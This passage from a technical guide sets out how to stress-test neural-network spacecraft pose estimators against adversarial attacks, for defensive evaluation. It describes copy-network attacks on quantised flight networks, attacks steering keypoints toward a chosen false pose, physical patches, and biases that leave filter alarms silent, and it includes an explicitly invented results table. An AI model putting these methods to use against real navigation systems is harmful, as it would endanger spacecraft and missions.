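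The sample should cover the target's possible attitudes evenly. One way to do this is to draw four numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide each by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives an evenly distributed unit quaternion. Choosing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly at random produces too many attitudes with extreme pitch.

Engineers should also add images that are likely to be hard, such as near-black frames and views in which a symmetrical target resembles its mirror image. Church and Nikolian's network made its largest errors on images like these. Engineers should report the results for these images separately, because including them would distort the failure rates for the main sample.

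### Four tests on the same images

The test runs the software on each image unaltered, with natural corruptions, with random noise and with crafted changes. Because the images are the same throughout, differences in failure rate come from the changes and not from a harder set of poses.

The natural corruptions should reproduce image problems that may occur in orbit, including glare, blur, compression and sensor faults. *Addressing camera sensors faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation and dataset of sensor faults, which could supplement the usual noise and blur.

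The random noise acts as a control for the crafted changes, so it must have the same norm. For an L∞ budget, the test moves every pixel up or down by ε at random. For an L2 budget, it draws Gaussian noise and scales it to length ε. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random patterns per image and checking that they cause failures less often than the white-box attack does. If the noise causes as many failures as the attack, either the budget is large enough to ruin any image or the attack is not working. Wang and colleagues did not include this control in their simulated rendezvous.

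Clipping can make the comparison unfair. Against black space, about half of the random changes would darken pixels that are already at zero, so they have no effect. Testers should therefore measure both patterns after clipping and rounding, then rescale the noise if its L2 norm has become smaller.

Texture also matters because shrinking an image blurs away more of a random speckle than of a smooth pattern. A smooth crafted pattern might therefore do more damage than speckle only because more of it reaches the network. To check this, testers can rotate the crafted pattern by 180° and apply it to the same image. Before clipping, the rotated pattern has the same norm and texture as the original, but it no longer lines up with the features it was meant to disturb. If it does as much damage as the original, the precise crafting was not important.

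The crafted tests need at least one strong multi-step attack, run separately to increase the estimated range, to decrease it and to change the estimated attitude. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, because it was never intended as a strong test. They also recommend attacks that use no gradients and attacks computed on a similar network. If the software includes a defence, the tests also need an adaptive attack. A network trained on one kind of attack must also be tested against others.

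### Attacking the version that flies

A flight processor may run a quantised network, which stores its values as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation makes these values change in small steps rather than smoothly, which can cause gradient masking and make the network look more robust than it is.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, used copied networks to attack 8-bit classifiers designed for very small processors. They sent one classifier 50,000 images, recorded the labels it returned and trained a larger network to imitate it. They then attacked the copy with PGD and FGSM, limiting changes to 8 brightness steps, and gave 1,000 of the altered images to the original 8-bit network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best of the score-based query attacks they used for comparison lowered it by only 19.7 percentage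 points.

The copies in this study agreed with the original networks on only 82% to 84% of predictions, so an attacker does not need an exact copy. On full-precision networks, the same method did worse than existing attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that quantised networks may have seemed robust because researchers used unsuitable attacks.

If a tester has the full-precision network, attacking it and reusing the altered images on the quantised version is necessary but may not be enough. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks on three small classifiers and found that images crafted for the full-precision versions transferred poorly to the quantised ones, with fewer attacks carrying over to the 8-bit versions than to the 16-bit ones. Quantisation also tended to weaken small changes to an image and could amplify larger ones, so testing only one small size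 of change could be misleading.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also shows the effect of the budget. Quantised networks without other protection could not resist attacks with a budget of 8 brightness steps, but at a budget of 1 step, networks with coarser quantisation were more robust.

These studies tested classifiers, so their percentages may not hold for pose networks. The safest approach is to use three attacks on the quantised network: images crafted on the full-precision network, images crafted on a copy trained to imitate the quantised network's outputs, and a direct query attack. The last two may work better on a pose estimator than on a classifier, because each query returns six continuous numbers instead of one label.

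### Attacking the whole chain

The pose network is only one part of the software. The system in *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) also has a detector, a navigation filter and quality measures for deciding whether a result is good enough to use. A test that starts with a perfectly cropped image skips the detector, and stopping at the keypoints skips the checks that might reject them.

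Budgets should apply to the full camera frame, because cropping and resizing change how much freedom an attacker has. A distant target in SPEED may have a bounding box only 27 pixels wide. Enlarging it to 448 × 448 gives the network 200,704 input values, but they come from only 729 camera pixels. An attack on the enlarged crop could change each value separately, which no change to the camera image could do, so it would exaggerate the danger at long range. For a linear output, the √d advantage of crafted changes over random ones is 448 when d is the number of network inputs, but 27 when d is the number of camera pixels.

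At close range, software may shrink a box 1,432 pixels wide to a 448-pixel crop. If it averages the pixels, each crop pixel comes from about ten camera pixels, and an attacker has to change all ten by one brightness step to change the crop pixel by one step. The L∞ norm of the change is the same in the camera image and the crop, but the L2 norm is 3.2 times larger in the camera image. So the same L2 budget on the crop would correspond to different-sized changes in the camera image at different ranges.

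The attack also has to account for PnP and outlier rejection. *6DAttack* exploits PnP's sensitivity by shifting the keypoints by a fixed, ordered offset, since changes that disrupt the geometry would fail. Outlier rejection is least likely to catch consistent errors like these, so the tests should include attacks that aim for a chosen false pose.

For every attacked image, testers should record how far the box moved, how far each keypoint moved, how many keypoints survived outlier rejection and the final pose error. These records show where the failure began. The final outcome should go into one of four categories:

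- acceptable pose
- wrong pose, accepted
- pose rejected by a check
- target not found.

The second outcome is usually the most dangerous, because the chaser may act on it. The last two can still end an approach, so the report should count them separately.

### Patterns that could exist on a target

Pixel-level attacks measure the margin, but testers also need patterns that someone could print or project. A printed pattern cannot change from frame to frame and must still work when seen through the camera. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises tests that optimise a new patch for every view, and instead keeps one patch fixed while varying the camera's path and the target's pose and distance. A spacecraft test can likewise render the same marking on the target throughout an approach.

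Testers should record the share of frames that fail, the longest run of consecutive failures, and whether the errors point in the same direction. A marking that causes 20 failures in a row may be more dangerous than one that causes 40 scattered failures, because the navigation filter gets no good measurements during the run. Testers should also repeat the approach with the marking replaced by a random pattern of the same size and average brightness.

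*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) shows how to display patches on screens in laboratory tests instead of printing each one, which makes it easy to control their position, size and orientation. The study used cardboard cut-outs for the people in the scene. A screen attached to a satellite mock-up could also speed up early trials, but it emits light, so it would stay visible in shadows that would hide a painted marking.

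The final trials should use the flight camera with its flight settings. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences in image processing between cameras strongly affected patch attacks.

The test should also include patterns beside the target. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) describes symmetrical background patterns that look similar from several viewpoints and mislead networks that estimate a camera's pose, in both digital and physical trials. A satellite in open space has no nearby surface to print them on, but a chaser approaching one part of a large station would see other surfaces behind that part.

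### Testing with the estimate in the loop

A wrong estimate in one frame may do little harm. Suppose the navigation filter closes 20% of the gap between its range prediction and each measurement, as in the earlier filter example. A single error of 0.30 m shifts the filter's range by 0.06 m, and ten accurate frames later less than 1 cm of the error remains. If the attacker instead adds 0.30 m to every measurement, the filter's error is 0.20 m after five frames, 0.27 m after ten and almost 0.30 m after twenty.

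Research on cars supports testing attacks over many frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking with a Kalman filter, a standard navigation filter, can compensate for occasional detection errors, so an attack has to succeed in several frames to mislead the whole system. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2020) treats the attack as a planning problem, in which each frame's error is chosen for its later effect on the filter.

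A robustness test should also cover intermittent attacks. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) points out that image attacks cause sporadic errors that do not follow the bell curve a standard Kalman filter assumes, and that these errors can make the filter unstable.

Closed-loop tests should cover a single bad frame, a short burst, intermittent errors, a steady bias and a slow drift. The simulated chaser has to keep its momentum and move from its true position, which the simulation by Wang and colleagues did not require. The tests should also include the delay before each pose becomes available. On the flight-like board used by Heydrich and colleagues, a pose was available just under 1.5 seconds after image capture. A chaser closing at 5 cm/s would travel about 7.5 cm in that time.

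Testers should record whether the chaser entered a keep-out zone, missed its stopping point or abandoned the approach, and how much propellant it used. They also need to repeat each attack with different starting positions and sensor noise, because one run for each combination gives little evidence of how often the attack would succeed. Even if the chaser never misses its stopping point in 30 runs, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

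If the filter has an alarm, its silence does not prove that the approach is safe. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) describes an attack on a simulated car that left the average number of alarms unchanged.

A test report should also state how often the alarm caught a bias immediately and how often it caught the bias later, because the filter settings that are best for one may not be best for the other. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) studied steady biases in linear systems with Gaussian noise. They proved that a Kalman filter makes a bias as detectable as possible at the moment it begins, but they had to search for other filter settings for detection one step later or after the errors had settled.

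### Rendered images, display benches and robots

Testers cannot practise the approach in orbit, and flight images are scarce. *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* (2025) adds that many are proprietary and few come with an accurate record of the true pose. Engineers therefore depend on three substitutes.

| Facility | What it can show about attacks | Main limits |
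|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | The effect of exact pixel changes, over thousands of images and complete approaches | Simplified camera and lighting |
| Display in front of a real camera | Whether a pattern survives the lens, sensor and image processing | No real surfaces or sunlight |
| Robots moving a camera and mock-up | Whether markings or projected light work on a solid object | Short distances, robot parts in view, errors in the recorded pose |

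Rebsamen, Höfflin and Wassner (2026), in *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space*, compare simulation, robotic facilities and their own display bench. They rate robotic facilities best for camera effects, simulation best for cost and speed, and their bench between the two. These ratings are qualitative and come from the bench's developers, who still plan to compare it with images from ESA's robotic facility. They recommend using all three in stages before a demonstration in orbit.

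The display bench has a 31.5-inch 4K screen up to 1 m from the camera inside a dark box, according to FH Zentralschweiz's *Visual Servoing Testbed (VSTB)*. The screen can show rendered images that change as the simulated chaser moves. With the SPEED camera at 1 m, each camera pixel would cover about 1.8 screen pixels in each direction, so the screen could show fairly fine patterns. However, a pattern that changes from one camera pixel to the next would need very precise alignment.

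Calibration can provide much of that precision. Another bench, at Stanford University, had an average alignment error of about 10 arcseconds in tests, or roughly a third of a pixel for the camera used. An error of that size would still blend neighbouring pixels and weaken a fine pattern. *RETINA* (2024) describes a similar bench with a precision of tens of arcseconds.

Screens also cannot match sunlight. The Lucerne display reaches a brightness of 1,000 nits, while a white surface in full sunlight near the Earth reaches roughly 40,000. The camera would need a longer exposure on the bench, so the display cannot realistically test blinding glare.

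Robotic facilities provide real surfaces and stronger light, but their range is limited. The German facility EPOS covers separations from 25 m down to contact, according to *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026). Stanford's robotic testbed allows up to 6 m between the camera and a half-scale mock-up, equivalent to 12 m at full scale.

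In *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025), Ahmed, Bates and colleagues used the Stanford testbed to check a closed-loop simulation. They ran the same close approach to the satellite Tango once with rendered images and once with photographs of the mock-up. With the photographs, the average position error rose from 0.046 m to 0.125 m, the average attitude error rose from 3.2° to 4.1°, and the chaser's manoeuvres required 20% more total change in velocity.

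A little over two hours into the photographic test, the keypoint estimates briefly became poor. The lighting had reduced contrast between the target and background, and part of the testbed was visible beside the spacecraft because the software had not masked it properly. The network produced faint or double-peaked heatmaps, and the filter correctly increased the uncertainty of its estimate.

This test contained no attack, which shows why laboratory attack trials also need runs without an attack on the same equipment. Otherwise, testers might blame a crafted pattern for a failure caused by a visible robot arm. Laboratory measurements of the true pose also contain errors, which averaged 2.9 mm and 0.35° in the Stanford calibration. The position error doubles at full scale. Ahmed and colleagues reasonably ignored these errors because the navigation errors were much larger, but 0.35° would matter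 in a test with a 1° attitude tolerance.

Rebsamen and colleagues found that image differences too small to see can affect pose estimates. Khan showed that the difference between rendered and laboratory images had become small, but used a measure of visual similarity. Engineers should therefore also compare the pose errors on matching rendered and laboratory images, and then check whether the images that fail under attack in simulation also fail on the bench.

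### Checking that the attack works

A low failure rate is good news only if the attack was capable of finding failures. Carlini and colleagues list several checks:

- Failure rates should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so a pose estimator that still seems to work has probably not received the altered image.
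- Multi-step attacks should do better than FGSM, and white-box attacks should do better than attacks without the weights. If a query attack finds failures that the gradient attack misses on many images, gradient masking is the likely reason.
- Doubling the number of steps should not find many more failures. If it does, the attack has stopped too early.

Testers should apply the first check to separate searches at each budget. They can then start the search at each larger budget from the worst image found at the smaller one, so that the reported failure rate can't fall as the budget grows. Doing this from the beginning would hide a faulty attack.

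Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six automatic indicators that a gradient attack has gone wrong, and ways to fix each problem, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas, so the indicators could help where the failure rate alone would not reveal a faulty attack.

Planting a failure is a more direct way to check whether the attack is strong enough. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends modifying the defended network so that it must contain an adversarial example, then running the original attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support a claim that the unmodified network is robust. For pose estimation, engineers could modify the network to return a wrong pose for one chosen image within the perturbation budget. The planted failure should be hard to find by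 chance, since even a weak attack could find an easy one.

Finally, testers should save each image that caused a failure as an ordinary file and run it through the deployed software again. Saving rounds and clips the pixel values, and if the failure then disappears, it occurred only in the attack program.

### What the computing costs

With 2,000 images, five budgets and 1,000 gradient steps for each, the main attack needs

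2,000 × 5 × 1,000 = 10 million steps.

An attack totalling 10 million steps takes about 28 hours at 100 steps a second. Running it separately for higher range, lower range and attitude would take about 83 hours, and using five random starts for each would take more than 17 days. A large network that runs at only 10 steps a second would take ten times as long.

The random-noise control can take even longer than the attack. Trying 10,000 patterns on every image at all five budgets requires 100 million runs, which would take about 93 hours if a run without a gradient calculation takes a third as long as a gradient step. Engineers could cut this to about 10 hours by using 10,000 patterns on 200 images and 100 on the others.

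Closed-loop attacks take about as much computing time again. Wang and colleagues ran 24 attacks at each budget, which lasted 12.5 frames on average. Repeating each attack 30 times, with 1,000 steps per frame, would take 9 million steps for one budget, or 25 hours excluding rendering.

These costs are modest for a space mission, but engineers would not want to repeat the whole campaign after every small change to the network. They could run a shorter test on 200 images during development and save the full campaign for the network they intend to fly.

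### Reporting the results

The main result should be a curve of failure rate against budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a second curve that plots failure rate against attack strength, measured in steps or queries. If the second curve is still rising at the end, a longer attack would probably find more failures.

As in AutoAttack, an image should count as a failure if any attack succeeds. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each breaks 40 images, but an attacker who can choose between them breaks 70. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend finding the worst result for each image before averaging.

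If testers also run a minimum-perturbation attack, which looks for the smallest change to each image that pushes the pose error past the tolerance, the failure rate at any budget ε is the share of images for which that change is ε or smaller. Engineers should report the median and the lowest sizes of this change, because the median doesn't show how small a change can cause failure on the most fragile images.

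The following table shows how the results might look for an L∞ budget on the full camera frame. **All the numbers are invented.** Each range band contains 500 images, and the budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Range | Tolerance | Clean | Random noise, 8 steps | Crafted, 2 steps | Crafted, 4 steps | Crafted, 8 steps | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0.60 m, 10° | 1.0% | 1.4% | 15% | 46% | 88% | 4.3 steps |
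| 10–20 m | 0.30 m, 5° | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8% | 31% | 79% | 5.6 steps |
| 5–10 m | 0.15 m, 3° | 0.4% | 0.6% | 5% | 22% | 68% | 6.4 steps |
| 3–5 m | 0.05 m, 2° | 1.2% | 1.6% | 21% | 58% | 93% | 3.6 steps |

In this example, random noise of 8 steps adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the failure rate, while crafted changes of the same size cause pose estimation to fail on most images. The average failure rate at 4 steps is 39%, but it is 58% in the closest distance band, where the chaser has the least room to recover. Engineers might respond by requiring a second sensor at distances below 5 m.

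The report should also give the largest pose error found in each band, in metres and degrees, and identify the attack that caused it. An error just over the tolerance and one that puts the target on the wrong side of the chaser each count as one failure, but their consequences are very different.

If the software can reject frames, engineers should report the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at several alarm thresholds. They should count false alarms separately for clean and naturally corrupted images, since harmless glare may trigger more of them than a clear view. They should also report how often a wrong pose passed every check, because a missed attack that barely changes the pose does little harm.

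### What a pass would allow

Suppose the mission limits accepted wrong poses to 1% at a budget of 2 steps, and the network stays below that limit in every band. The engineers could claim that the listed attacks, with the stated computing effort, rarely broke the tolerance under the tested conditions. This would justify moving on to more expensive laboratory tests, or choosing this network over one that failed the same campaign.

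The test would not prove that no harmful image exists within the budget, which only a formal proof could do. It also would not cover a larger sticker, another target or a compromised navigation computer. Carlini and colleagues stress that even a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, so the test's reviewers still have to look for attacks the testers missed.

A failed pixel-level test is a good reason to improve the network or restrict how the mission uses it, but the closed-loop and laboratory results should carry more weight in deciding whether an approach is safe. Carlini and colleagues argue that a network vulnerable to small pixel changes is almost certainly vulnerable under more realistic conditions. This may be less true in orbit, where few people can reach either the image data or the target.

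The result applies only to the version tested. If engineers change the weights, quantisation, cropping or camera settings, they should compute new attacks, because the old altered images may no longer cause the largest errors.
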